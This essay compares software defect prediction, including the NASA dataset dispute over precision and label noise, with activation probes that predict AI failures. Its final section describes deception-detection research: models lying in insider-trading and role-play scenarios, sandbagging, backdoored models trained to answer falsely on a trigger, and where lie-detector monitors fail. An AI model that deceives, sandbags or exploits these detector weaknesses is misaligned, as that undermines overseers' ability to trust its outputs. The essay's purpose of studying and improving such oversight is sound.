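# Lessons from software defect prediction for forecasting AI model failures from internal features

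## Defect predictors, failure predictors and how they are scored

Software defect prediction estimates which parts of a program contain mistakes before anyone has found them. Few teams can review and test all their code with equal care, so they use a predictor to score every part and start with the parts that score worst. Fenton and Neil (1999), in *Software metrics*, date the first attempt to 1971, when Akiyama used a crude regression to estimate defects per thousand lines of code from the size of the code. Hall, Beecham and colleagues, in *A Systematic Literature Review on Fault Prediction Performance in Software Engineering*, identified 208 fault prediction studies from 2000 to 2010.

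AI researchers now build similar predictors. While a large language model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers, called activations or hidden states. A probe is a small classifier that uses those numbers to predict a label, such as whether the model's answer will be wrong. Probes are one kind of failure predictor, which is any score meant to identify in advance, or before release, which outputs or runs of an AI model will fail. A run is one attempt by a model at one task. Many runs now come from agents, which are models that work through a task in many steps, using tools such as a code editor. People in the field have noticed the resemblance to defect prediction. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026), for example, cites defect-risk estimation as an established way of predicting trouble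 before execution.

The quality of such a score matters most when someone wants to use it in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. For example, a developer might argue that a coding agent can safely change a payroll program because a failure predictor sends the risky changes to a human reviewer. The evidence would be the predictor's record on changes with known outcomes.

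### Faults and failures

Defect predictors and probes predict different things, and engineers have standard terms for the difference. In *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues define a failure as an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is a part of the system's state that can lead to a failure, and a fault is the cause of an error. A fault can stay dormant for a long time. For example, if a function divides total sales by the number of customers, the fault exists from the day a programmer writes the line, but nothing fails until somebody runs the program with an empty customer list.

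Defect predictors look for faults. Hall and colleagues explain in a footnote that "fault", "defect" and "bug" all mean something static in the code, as opposed to the failure that may result from it. A probe instead predicts failures. It outputs the probability that a given answer will be wrong, but does not identify which of the model's weights (the numbers set by training) are responsible.

Faults found in testing can be a poor guide to failures in operation. Fenton and Neil describe data from two releases of a major commercial system with many hundreds of modules. Almost all the faults that testers found before release were in modules that later showed almost no faults in operation. One possible explanation is that testers may have worked hardest on the modules with many known faults and fixed them, while other modules looked good because nobody had tested them much. Fenton and Neil had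 no data on testing effort to check this, and they don't claim that the result generalizes. Still, a predictor trained on faults found in testing may partly learn where the testers looked.

### Building a defect predictor

Some defect predictors score modules, which can be functions, files or compiled binaries. Others score individual code changes as developers submit them.

Metrics are measured properties of each module. *ReDef* (2025), a study of defect prediction for code changes, divides the usual ones into two groups. Product metrics describe the code itself, including its size, its complexity and how strongly its parts depend on one another. Process metrics describe its history, such as how much of it changed recently, which developers own it and how many defects it has had before. A well-known product metric is McCabe's cyclomatic number, which counts the independent paths through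 a piece of code. According to Fenton and Neil, Hewlett-Packard required a redesign of any module that scored above 16, which is in effect a simple defect predictor with one metric and a fixed threshold.

The third step is to attach labels, which is hard because projects do not keep lists of their defective files. Researchers reconstruct such a list from the version history, which stores every change (a "commit") with a short message, and the issue tracker, where people report bugs. They usually use an algorithm called SZZ. According to *Issues with SZZ* (Herbold, Trautsch and colleagues, 2019), the algorithm searches commit messages for numbers that match an issue and runs four checks on each match, such as whether the issue ever had the status "fixed" and whether the commit's author was also responsible for the issue. A commit that passes two checks counts as a bug fix. One check is enough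 if the message also contains a word like "bug" or "fix".

In its second stage, SZZ traces each line that the fix touched back to the last earlier change to that line, and treats that change as a candidate for the one that introduced the bug. Datasets that label whole releases have tended to skip this stage. Many instead mark a file as defective if a bug fix touched it within six months of the release.

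The resulting labels are poor. Herbold and colleagues compared them with better labels, from manual validation and improved heuristics, for 398 releases of 38 Apache projects. Only about half of the commits that SZZ identifies as bug fixes are bug fixes, partly because people file improvement requests as bugs. With the six-month window, for every file correctly labelled defective, one or two sound files are also labelled defective (the article gives both figures) and two defective files are missed.

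Errors on this scale do more harm in testing than in training. Herbold and colleagues found that wrong labels had no significant effect in the training data but could significantly change the measured performance when they were in the test data. In their example, 25 of 100 files are defective, but the labels mark 50 as defective. A useless predictor that flags all 100 files then appears to be right half the time, when it is right a quarter of the time.

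With metrics and labels in one table, a row per module, training a classifier is fairly routine. There is no shortage of classifiers to choose from: *Understanding Software Defect Prediction* (2026) started from a pool of 40, from naive Bayes to neural networks, and then reduced it, since many variants made much the same predictions. Elaborate methods have no obvious advantage here. In the review by Hall and colleagues, the predictors that performed well tended to use simple techniques such as logistic regression. This technique gives each metric x a weight w, adds up the weighted metrics, and turns the sum into a probability p between 0 and 1:

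p = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ))

Training means finding the weights, and the constant b, that best fit the labelled modules.

Finally, the classifier scores modules that were not used to train it. Hall and colleagues count a study as prediction only if it keeps training and test data separate. Researchers often do this by cross-validation, in which they split the data into, say, ten parts, train on nine, test on the tenth, and repeat until every part has been used for testing. *Toward a consistent performance evaluation for defect prediction models* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two ways of using the scores. In classification, the team sets a threshold and inspects every module above it, which implicitly assumes that there are enough people to do so. In ranking, the team starts with the highest-scoring module and works down the list until the budget runs out.

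### Building a probe

Building a probe starts with a model and a large set of gradable tasks. For example, *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (Di Cicco, 2026) used Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a small open model, and 444 programming problems from the LiveCodeBench benchmark. The model made one first attempt at each problem.

The next step is to record activations. A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. Every token has its own list of activations at every layer, so the researcher has to choose which tokens and layers to use. In Di Cicco's experiment, the model had 36 layers, with 2,560 numbers per token at each. The probe used only the last token of the prompt, when the model had read the problem but written nothing. The layer was chosen from the top eight by cross-validation within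 the training data. Choosing the layer that does best on the test data would make the result look better than it is.

Labels came from unit tests, which check whether code gives the right outputs. The model's first attempt failed on 266 of the 444 problems. The probe compressed the 2,560 numbers into fewer, then applied logistic regression, the same method as in defect prediction. Over 50 random splits into training and test problems, it reached an average AUROC of 0.881. AUROC measures how well a score ranks failures above successes, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A classifier using only prompt length reached 0.657. Di Cicco then removed from each activation whatever a linear function of prompt length could explain, and the probe still reached 0.842, so length accounts for little of the result. Other properties of the problem, such as its topic, might account for more, and the study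 covers only one small model on one benchmark.

A probe's score is hard to interpret without knowing which definition of failure the probe predicts. A model that samples its answers at random can get a question right once and wrong the next time, so Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, had their models answer each question repeatedly, five times for the largest model and up to 50 times for smaller ones. They counted a model as successful either when the most common of five answers was right or when a single answer, produced without random sampling, was right. For the probe, they tried different layers, different positions among the last few tokens of the fixed text that leads into the model's reply, and different strengths of a penalty that keeps the probe's weights small. For one small mathematics model, the probe's AUROC was 0.84 on single answers and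 0.76 on the majority of five. For a general-purpose model of the same size, the AUROC was higher on the majority (0.85) than on single answers (0.68).

Some probes use activations from finished code or partial agent runs rather than from the prompt alone. Ribeiro and Devanbu (2025), in *On LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*, gave models pairs of finished solutions to the same task, one right and one wrong. They recorded the activations at the last token, subtracted one set from the other, and extracted the main direction in which the differences varied. The position of a new piece of code along that direction is its correctness score. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues cut agent runs off after one, three, five and ten turns and trained a separate probe at each point. They needed a collection of runs from models with public weights, because replaying a run to record its activations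 requires the weights. Most public collections of agent runs do not meet that condition.

### Recall, precision and the other measures

Both fields score their predictors with the same few metrics. In a hypothetical example, a predictor examines 1,000 modules and flags 160.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defective | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| Sound | 90 | 810 | 900 |
| Total | 160 | 840 | 1,000 |

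The base rate is the share of all cases that are defective, here 100 out of 1,000, or 10%. In Di Cicco's experiment, the base rate of failure was 60%. The remaining definitions follow *A Systematic Review of Fault Prediction Approaches used in Software Engineering* (Beecham, Hall and colleagues, 2010), which examined 148 studies. Recall is the share of defective modules that the predictor flags, here 70 out of 100, or 70%. The false-alarm rate is the share of sound modules that it flags, here 90 out of 900, or 10%. Precision is the share of flagged modules that are defective, here 70 out of 160, or 44%.

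The false-alarm rate is easily confused with precision. This predictor raises a false alarm on only one sound module in ten, yet more than half of its alarms are false because sound modules far outnumber defective ones. The share of alarms that are false grows as defects become rarer.

The most useful measure depends on the user. Beecham and colleagues suggest that makers of safety-critical systems may care more about recall, since they want to catch as many defects as possible, and that a business in a hurry to release may care more about precision. If the team inspects the flagged modules and releases the others, the residual risk also matters. This is the failure rate among cases released without review. Here 30 of the 840 unflagged modules are defective, or 3.6%.

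Accuracy, the share of all cases the predictor gets right, is the most familiar measure but the least useful. The predictor in the table has an accuracy of 88%, while one that never flagged anything would score 90%. Beecham and colleagues warn that reporting accuracy while ignoring the balance of the data may greatly inflate a model's apparent performance.

Recall, precision and the false-alarm rate all depend on the threshold at which the predictor raises a flag. Lowering the threshold raises recall and usually raises the false-alarm rate too. Plotting recall against the false-alarm rate for every possible threshold gives the receiver operating characteristic curve, and AUROC is the area under it. Equivalently, AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen failure gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen success, with ties counted as half.

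The AUROC can be calculated from the table if the predictor has only two scores, high for the flagged modules and low for the others. There are 100 × 900 = 90,000 ways to pair a defective module with a sound one. The defective module has the higher score in 70 × 810 = 56,700 of these pairs. The scores tie in another 70 × 90 + 30 × 810 = 30,600 pairs, which count as half and so add 15,300. The AUROC is (56,700 + 15,300) / 90,000 = 0.80.

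AUROC is an average over pairs of runs, so its value depends on which pairs are included. Pooled AUROC compares runs from all tasks, while within-task AUROC compares only runs of the same task by the same model. AUROC also doesn't use a specific threshold, so it doesn't measure how many alarms somebody will have to deal with.

### How far the two fields match

Set side by side, the parts of the two kinds of predictor pair off like this:

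| Defect prediction | AI failure prediction |
|---|---|
| Module | Run |
| Metric | Activation |
| Project | Dataset or model |
| Inspection effort | Human review or compute |

Each row is a hypothesis that cases from the two fields can support or undermine, and there are reasons to doubt every one. If the hypotheses are true, what went wrong in defect prediction is a fair guide to what will go wrong with probes.

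A software module persists, so an engineer who finds a fault in it can repair it permanently, whereas a reviewer who catches a model's wrong answer has dealt with only that answer. A probe that uses only the prompt also scores the prompt rather than individual runs, because the same prompt produces the same activations, and so the same score, on every attempt.

A named metric such as lines of code means the same thing in any project that uses the same language, whereas the 700th activation in one model doesn't correspond to the 700th in another. The third row therefore covers two cases. A probe can be applied unchanged to a new dataset, much as a defect predictor can be applied to a new project, but researchers ordinarily train a new probe for each new model, as Lugoloobi and colleagues did.

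The last row looks the safest, since in both fields somebody has limited resources and wants to use them where the failures are, but the resources differ. Inspecting a module takes an engineer's time. A suspect answer can go to a human reviewer or to a stronger, more expensive model. Lugoloobi and colleagues did roughly the latter when they used their probes to decide which of several models should answer a question. Sending the answer to a stronger model uses only computation, but that model can also be wrong.

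## NASA flight software: rare defects and the dispute over precision

*Data Mining Static Code Attributes to Learn Defect Predictors*, published by Tim Menzies, Jeremy Greenwald and Art Frank in 2007, is one of the most cited studies in defect prediction. It used public data from NASA projects, in which each row described one module by about three dozen product metrics. These included lines of code, McCabe's cyclomatic number and Halstead's metrics, which start from counts of operators and operands. In *Retrospective*, Menzies (2025) recalls that researchers in the 1990s debated at length and rather heatedly, with little data, which of these metrics was best. The 2007 study dropped every metric that did not improve the predictions. This left only two or three metrics in each dataset, and no single metric remained in most of the datasets.

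The classifier was naive Bayes, a simple method that treats the metrics as independent of each other. Its mean recall was 71% and its mean false-alarm rate was 25%. Neither figure reflects the share of modules that are defective, which ranged from less than 0.5% to almost 50% in the NASA data.

### Zhang and Zhang's objection

Zhang and Zhang replied in the same year that the predictors were "not satisfactory for practical use", because precision was between 2% and 32% on seven of the eight datasets. The original study had not reported precision, so they worked it out from the figures it did report. The number of correct flags is the recall times the number of defective modules (the positives), and the number of false alarms is the false-alarm rate times the number of sound modules (the negatives). Dividing the correct flags by all flags then gives:

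precision = 1 / (1 + (negatives / positives) × (false-alarm rate / recall))

The worst case was a dataset called PC2, which Gray, Bowes and colleagues, in *Further Thoughts on Precision*, work through in full. PC2 has 5,589 modules, of which 23 are defective, so there are 242 sound modules for each defective one. Recall on PC2 was 72% and the false-alarm rate was 14%. The formula gives 242 × (0.14 / 0.72) ≈ 47 false alarms for each correct flag, and a precision of 1/48, or about 2%. In whole modules, the results look roughly like this:

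| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defective | 17 | 6 | 23 |
| Sound | 779 | 4,787 | 5,566 |
| Total | 796 | 4,793 | 5,589 |

Even a much better predictor would have low precision on PC2. If it caught all 23 defective modules with a false-alarm rate of 5%, it would flag about 300 modules, of which about 280 would not be defective. The next table shows how precision depends on the base rate. The third column applies the formula to the average result of the 2007 study, and the last column is from Gray and colleagues.

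| Dataset | Base rate | Precision at recall 71%, false-alarm rate 25% | Precision at recall 100%, false-alarm rate 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| PC2 | 0.4% | 1% | 8% |
| PC5 | 3.0% | 8% | 38% |
| PC1 | 6.9% | 17% | 59% |
| JM1 | 19.3% | 40% | 83% |
| KC4 | 48.8% | 73% | 95% |

Gray and colleagues also found that sorting the modules of PC2 by lines of code and flagging the 796 longest gives the same four counts as naive Bayes. They found much the same on two more of the eight datasets. At that threshold, the classifier did no better on PC2 than a method that needs no training. Module size may also explain much of what other defect predictors learn. In addition, the NASA data contain repeated records, which can make a classifier look better than it is.

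### The reply

Menzies and three colleagues answered Zhang and Zhang, also in 2007. They argued that low precision is acceptable when missing a defect has serious consequences or checking for one takes little effort, and that precision is a poor measure because it varies so much between datasets.

The argument about costs is correct but limited. On PC2, a team would find 17 of the 23 defective modules by checking the flagged modules, which are 14% of the total. It would check about 47 modules for each defective one it found, compared with 243 if it picked modules at random. At half an hour per check, that is about 23 hours of work per defective module, which might be worthwhile for software that controls a spacecraft but not for software whose failures do little harm. The unflagged modules would also be less risky, since 0.13% of them are defective, compared with 0.41% of all modules. Menzies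 later cited a telecommunications company where a defect predictor found 87% of defects and reduced inspection effort by 72%.

But ranking the modules by length offers the same tradeoff on PC2. The reply shows that a predictor with 2% precision can be worth using, but that is not a reason to prefer naive Bayes to a line count. The longest modules probably take the longest to inspect, so counting modules understates the effort required.

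The argument about instability is weaker. Precision varies greatly between datasets, as the table of base rates shows, which is a good reason not to average it over several datasets or to compare classifiers tested on different ones. But a team working on PC2 has only one base rate, and precision at that rate determines how much of its work will be wasted. Precision can also be unstable because a dataset has few defects, but then recall is unstable too. If the classifier had flagged the same number of modules but caught 14 defective ones instead of 17, precision would have dropped from 2.1% to 1.8% and recall from 74% to 61%.

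Zhang and Zhang wanted researchers to report precision instead of the false-alarm rate. Researchers don't have to choose if they report all four counts (true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives), because readers can calculate either measure from them. Readers can also estimate precision at another base rate, provided that recall and the false-alarm rate stay the same there.

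Menzies, who edits the journal *Automated Software Engineering*, now rejects papers based on these NASA datasets, including PC2, without review. He thinks researchers have relied on such old data for too long.

### The Matthews correlation coefficient

Researchers often compare classifiers by a single number, commonly F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. F1 ignores the defect-free modules that a predictor correctly leaves unflagged. Yao and Shepperd (2020), in *Assessing Software Defection Prediction Performance*, illustrate the problem with two examples in which F1 is 0.5. In the first, a predictor examines 20 modules and produces five correct flags, five false alarms, five misses and five correctly unflagged modules, which is no better than guessing. In the second, a predictor examines 100 modules and produces the same numbers of correct flags, false alarms and misses, but correctly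 leaves 85 modules unflagged.

They recommend the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which uses all four counts. With TP for correct flags, FP for false alarms, FN for misses and TN for sound modules left alone, it is:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

MCC is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions unrelated to the truth, and negative for predictions worse than guessing. In the two examples it is 0 and 0.44. Using MCC instead of F1 can change which classifier ranks higher. Yao and Shepperd collected 4,017 comparisons between classifiers from eight studies that reported both measures. In 23% of them, the classifier with the higher F1 had the lower MCC.

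For PC2, the MCC is (17 × 4,787 − 779 × 6) / √(796 × 23 × 5,566 × 4,793), or about 0.11. This is a fairer summary than recall and the false-alarm rate on their own. However, MCC also depends on the base rate. With the same recall and false-alarm rate, it would be 0.60 on a dataset where half the modules were defective. MCC also ignores the consequences of misses and false alarms, so it can't be used alone to decide whether the PC2 predictor is worth using.

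### Precision-recall curves

MCC describes a predictor at one threshold. A precision-recall curve plots precision against recall at every threshold, and researchers use the area under it as an alternative to AUROC. A predictor that scores modules at random has an area close to the base rate, about 0.004 for PC2, and an AUROC of 0.5 on any dataset. Gray and colleagues prefer precision-recall curves for defect prediction because defects are usually rare.

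That advice is common in machine learning, but McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, show that it is too general. They rewrite both areas as averages over the defective modules. Take the score of each defective module in turn as the threshold t. Let F(t) be the false-alarm rate at that threshold, A(t) the share of all modules that score above it, and b the base rate. Then:

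AUROC = 1 − average of F(t)

area under the precision-recall curve = 1 − (1 − b) × average of F(t) / A(t)

Few modules score above a threshold near the top of the ranking, so A(t) is small there and false alarms count for more in the area under the precision-recall curve. For example, swapping a defective module with the sound one ranked immediately above it increases that area more if the pair is near the top, whereas AUROC improves by the same amount wherever the pair is.

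The area under the precision-recall curve therefore suits a team that will inspect only the highest-scoring modules and wants few wasted checks. It is a poor guide for a team that must not miss a defect, even when defects are rare, because that team should worry most about defective modules with low scores. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) likewise warns against confusing how rare an event is with how serious a wrong prediction would be.

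The area under the precision-recall curve can also mislead when some groups of cases fail more often than others. In one simulation, McDermott and colleagues gave two groups base rates of 5% and 1%. At each step they tried 15 small random changes to the ranking and kept the best. Judging the changes by AUROC improved the ranking within both groups, while judging them by the area under the precision-recall curve improved it within the 5% group and made it worse within the 1% group.

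### Resampling the training data

A classifier trained to minimise total errors can make few errors on PC2 by labelling every module sound, so researchers often resample the training data until it contains equal numbers of defective and sound modules. Undersampling discards sound modules at random, and oversampling duplicates defective ones. A popular method called SMOTE instead creates artificial defective modules. It takes a defective module and one of its nearest defective neighbours, and places a new module at a random point on the line between them. For example, a new module halfway between modules of 100 and 140 lines would have 120 lines, and its other metrics would also be halfway between theirs.

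Resampling does nothing to the base rate in the code that the team will inspect, but it does change the probabilities that the classifier outputs. In the ideal case, random undersampling or oversampling to equal numbers has this effect on the odds (the probability of a defect divided by the probability of no defect):

odds after resampling = true odds × (negatives / positives)

On PC2, the multiplier is 242. A module with a 2% chance of being defective has odds of about 0.02, which become 4.9 after resampling, or a probability of 83%. Every module's odds grow by the same factor, so the ranking stays the same, and so does AUROC. The classifier flags many more modules at the usual 50% threshold, but the team could have flagged the same ones without resampling by lowering the threshold to 0.4%.

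Real classifiers only approximate this, but experiments on defect data roughly match the arithmetic. In *The Impact of Class Rebalancing Techniques on the Performance and Interpretation*, Tantithamthavorn, Hassan and Matsumoto (2018) tested four resampling methods with seven classifiers on 101 datasets. They resampled only the training data and used a threshold of 50% throughout. Recall rose on average by 18 percentage points with undersampling and 10 with SMOTE, while precision fell. AUROC and MCC barely changed in most cases, but measures of the predicted probabilities did.

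Resampling also changed which metrics ranked as most important. Of the metrics ranked most important after resampling, only 55% to 62% had also ranked that high before it for logistic regression, and only 23% to 34% for neural networks. A team that uses a predictor to learn why its code fails should therefore be careful with resampling. Tantithamthavorn and colleagues still recommend it to teams that want higher recall, but their experiment does not show that it works better than lowering the threshold.

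Song, Guo and Shepperd (2018) are somewhat more positive in *A Comprehensive Investigation of the Role of Imbalanced Learning*. They combined 27 datasets, seven classifiers, seven sets of metrics and 17 ways of handling rare defects, including doing nothing, which produced 22,491 results. Besides resampling, the methods included training many classifiers on different samples and combining their votes. Compared with doing nothing, the methods raised MCC by 0.05 on average but lowered it in about 28% of cases.

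The benefit depended heavily on the classifier. On the datasets with rarer defects, MCC rose by 0.20 for support vector machines, which separate the two classes with a boundary, but by only 0.005 for naive Bayes, the classifier from the 2007 NASA study. Tantithamthavorn and colleagues did not test support vector machines, which may partly explain why they saw so little change in MCC. The 17 options did not include keeping the original classifier and lowering its threshold, so some of the gains may come from flagging more modules.

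PC2 is also far more imbalanced than any dataset Song and colleagues tested. Their most extreme dataset had 44 defect-free modules for each defective one, compared with 242 in PC2. Most defect datasets are much more balanced, with a median ratio of about four to one across 106 public datasets.

Some studies do find that resampling improves the ranking itself. Malhotra and Jain (2022), in *Predicting defects in imbalanced data using resampling methods*, tried ten methods with 15 classifiers on 12 Apache datasets and reported improvements in AUROC, recall and two measures that combine recall with the false-alarm rate. They did not report precision, so it is hard to judge how many false alarms resampling added. Defect rates in their datasets ranged from roughly 10% to 34%, so the results are weak evidence about defects as rare as those in PC2.

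Evidence from outside software helps explain the disagreement. Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues (2026), in *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic*, compared SMOTE with no resampling across many datasets and classifiers. SMOTE scored higher in 83.5% of the comparisons on G-mean, the geometric mean of recall and one minus the false-alarm rate, but in only 49.7% on AUROC and 34.3% on the area under the precision-recall curve. With two strong classifiers, lowering the threshold gave a better G-mean than SMOTE. The paper also describes a benchmark by Kovács on 104 datasets, in which SMOTE raised the mean AUROC of a decision tree from 0.812 to 0.881. Resampling can therefore help weaker classifiers, though that benchmark did not include strong classifiers or a tuned threshold.

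Some apparent gains come from a mistake in testing. If researchers run SMOTE before they split the data, it builds some artificial training cases by interpolating between real cases that end up in the test set, so the classifier has in effect seen part of the test. Intharah and colleagues estimate that 37% of applications of SMOTE resample the whole dataset before splitting it.

The evidence that resampling makes predicted probabilities less accurate is stronger than the evidence that it improves ranking. In *Tipping the Balance*, Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026) retrained medical risk predictors on ten datasets covering 605,842 patients. Resampling to equal class sizes lowered AUROC by 0.002 to 0.01, depending on the method. It also worsened the Brier score by 0.03 to 0.08. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, counted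 as 0 or 1. This matters whenever someone uses the probability itself, for example to decide whether a risk is low enough to accept.

Probes raise the same problem even without deliberate resampling. Ribeiro and Devanbu used pairs of right and wrong solutions, so half of the solutions in their data are wrong. If a probe trained on such data outputs a risk of 83%, and failures in use are as rare as defects in PC2, the true risk is about 2%. Dividing the odds by 242 corrects the error, but only if the developer knows the base rate in use and failures there produce the same activations as failures in the training data.

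## Deception detectors: rare failures with uncertain labels

Some researchers train probes to detect when a language model is deceiving someone, for example by hiding a mistake from its user or pretending not to know something. Models rarely do this unprompted, so positive cases are scarce, as they are in PC2. The labels are also harder to check than defect labels. An engineer who doubts a defect label can inspect the module, but when a model makes a false statement, it is often unclear whether it was deceiving anyone.

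### A probe trained on honest and deceptive instructions

Much of this work builds on *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025). *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes the earlier paper's method. The training examples come in pairs, and the researchers insert the same statement of fact as the model's reply in both, such as that the blue whale is the largest mammal. In one example, the instructions are "Pretend you are an honest person making statements about the world", and in the other, "deceptive" replaces "honest". The researchers then train a logistic regression to predict from the activations which instruction the model received.

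The researchers leave out the last five tokens of each reply, so the activations come from before the statement becomes true or false. They want the probe to learn the intention to deceive rather than the falsity of the sentence. To score a new reply, they average the probe's output over the reply's tokens.

*Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026) lists four of the test sets: one of role-playing, two based on insider trading, and one of sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on an evaluation). *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) points out that the training lies were instructed, whereas the model deceived spontaneously in scenarios such as insider trading. The probe's AUROC was still above 0.96 on sets such as insider trading and sandbagging, according to Natarajan and colleagues. Its reported recall was at least 96% at a false-alarm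 rate of 1%.

That recall depends on a threshold, which is meant to be set so that only 1% of replies to ordinary instructions from Alpaca, a public dataset, score above it. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, found that the released code instead pools the tokens from all the replies and sets the threshold so that 1% of tokens score above it, which gives long replies more weight. After they corrected this, recall on the role-playing set fell from 96% to 73.2%. The corrected threshold must therefore be higher, so the original one flagged more than 1% of ordinary replies. AUROC doesn't use a threshold, so it doesn't reveal this kind of mistake.

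### One deceptive output in 10,000

Suppose a developer uses a probe with a recall of 95% and a false-alarm rate of 1% on a model that deceives somebody in one output out of 10,000. The rate is invented, since nobody knows the real one. A million outputs would look like this:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Honest | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
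| Total | 10,094 | 989,906 | 1,000,000 |

Precision is 95 out of 10,094, or 0.94%. The formula from the NASA dispute gives the same result: 9,999 × (0.01 / 0.95) ≈ 105 false alarms for each true alarm. For half of the alarms to be true, the false-alarm rate would have to be about one in 10,500, and the developer would need a very large sample of honest outputs to measure a rate that low.

Whether the probe is still usable depends on how long its alarms take to review and how much harm the deception would do. If a person spends five minutes on each alarm, reviewing the alarms from a million outputs takes about 840 hours, or nearly nine hours for each deceptive output found. Nine hours is little time to spend catching an output that would have sabotaged a payroll system, but far too much to spend catching insincere praise for a poem.

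The developer could also have a stronger model check the alarms before people do. If that model keeps 90% of the true alarms and only 1% of the false ones, people review about 185 cases, of which 46% are deceptive, and overall recall drops to about 86%. These figures assume that the two detectors make unrelated mistakes, which is optimistic, because an honest output that triggers one may well trigger the other. Another option is a minor automatic response, such as making an agent wait for a second check before it deletes anything, so that a false alarm causes only a short delay.

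The base rate is also much higher if an auditor looks for lies where they are likely. If a model lies half the time when asked about a certain goal, the same probe has a precision of 99% on those answers. Cooney and colleagues distinguish a "weak hope" for lie detectors from a "strong hope". Under the weak hope, a detector is one of several tools for finding undesired goals, and a moderate signal is enough. Under the strong hope, a detector can support, for example, the claim that there is at least a 95% probability that a model does not believe it has a particular goal. A safety case might rest on such a claim, which requires a far more reliable detector.

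This assumes that the false-alarm rate stays at 1% in use. Natarajan and colleagues cite earlier findings that probes of this type often flag fiction and role play, so a threshold based on ordinary instructions may produce more false alarms on such text. If users write a lot of fiction and the false-alarm rate rises to 3%, precision falls to 0.3%.

### Why clear examples are hard to find

A detector's measured recall is only as reliable as the examples labelled deceptive. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers do not yet have the examples they need. All three work at Google DeepMind, and Chughtai also worked on the 2025 probe. Their paper focuses on strategic deception, in which a system systematically tries to give someone a false belief to achieve something.

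Much apparently deceptive behaviour may be a reflex. Smith and colleagues give the example of a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then plays in the garden. The dog may be planning to fool its owner, or it may just have learned that whining gets the door opened. A model fine-tuned to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice may not be trying to make Alice believe anything. To tell the difference, researchers have to vary the situation and check whether the behaviour depends on what the other party believes. A probe that detects plans might miss reflexes without being faulty, so test results are hard to interpret when the test set mixes the two.

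Role play is another difficulty, because the easiest way to get a model to deceive is to put it in a story. In one prompt from MASK, a benchmark of honesty under pressure, the model is a secret service agent who must hide a security breach from the President. Gemini 2.5 Pro replied that all was well, but added stage directions about its posture and steady voice, as if writing fiction. Under MASK's scoring, the reply would count as dishonest. When Smith and colleagues asked Gemini who would most likely write such prompts, it often answered that an AI safety researcher would, but it seldom gave that answer for prompts from real applications. The insider-trading scenario has the same weakness, since the model plays a trading bot called Alpha that makes an illegal trade and then has to answer its boss's questions.

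A prompt can also change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a rival model, and then found it very hard to get Gemini to say otherwise. Telling it to *pretend* to be Qwen did not have this effect. A researcher who assumes that Gemini still knows its real identity in the first case would label its answers as lies, although they may be sincere.

Some evidence suggests that these distinctions affect how well probes work. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) reports AUROCs of 0.94 and 0.98 for a lie detector on two Llama models, using test data that mix instructed and spontaneous lies. When the two types were tested separately, the detector was almost perfect on instructed lies but barely distinguished spontaneous ones from the truth. The pooled AUROCs therefore obscure a failure on spontaneous lies, which matter most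 for safety. In *Rift* (2026), a probe trained on English lies separated lies from honest answers perfectly in four other languages. Results like this are less reassuring than they look because the lies came from prompts that elicited lying.

Defect researchers also had bad labels, but Herbold and colleagues could measure how bad they were by checking the commits. Nobody has a similarly trustworthy set of labels for strategic deception.

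### LIARS' BENCH

One response is to study lies instead of deception. LIARS' BENCH (Kretschmar, Laurito and colleagues, 2025) does this with 72,863 lies and honest responses that four open models produced. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) summarises the benchmark's definition: a model lies when it asserts something it believes to be false, and its belief is whatever it consistently asserts under no pressure to lie. This definition avoids the question of intent but still requires a judgement about belief.

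The benchmark has seven datasets. Three contain instructed lies, insider trading, and lies by models fine-tuned to answer falsely when a trigger appears. The table describes the other four and gives results for Mistral-Small-3.1-24B from *Beyond Liars' Bench* (Moustafa, Feser and Mai, 2026). The middle columns show the AUROC of a logistic regression probe trained on other data, using activations from 20% and 66% of the way through the model's layers. The last column shows the AUROC of a probe trained on half of the same dataset and tested on the other half. This probe uses activations from the later layer, taken from a follow-up question about whether the response was deceptive.

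| Dataset | The lie | Other data, 20% depth | Other data, 66% depth | Same dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convincing game | On instruction, the model makes a false claim about itself, such as being human | 0.76 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Gender secret | A fine-tuned model denies knowing the user's gender | 0.40 | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Harm-pressure choice | The model picks a wrong answer to a hazardous question | 0.64 | 0.31 | 0.82 |
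| Harm-pressure knowledge report | The model denies knowing the answer to a hazardous question | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.95 |

The original benchmark results were also poor. At a threshold that flags 1% of ordinary answers, probes trained on instruction pairs were close to chance on most datasets. On the knowledge reports, the AUROC for Llama 3.3 70B was 0.12, so the probe usually gave honest answers higher deception scores than lies. A language model used to judge the transcripts was the best detector overall, but it could not detect these lies either, because the transcripts don't show which facts the tested model had learned.

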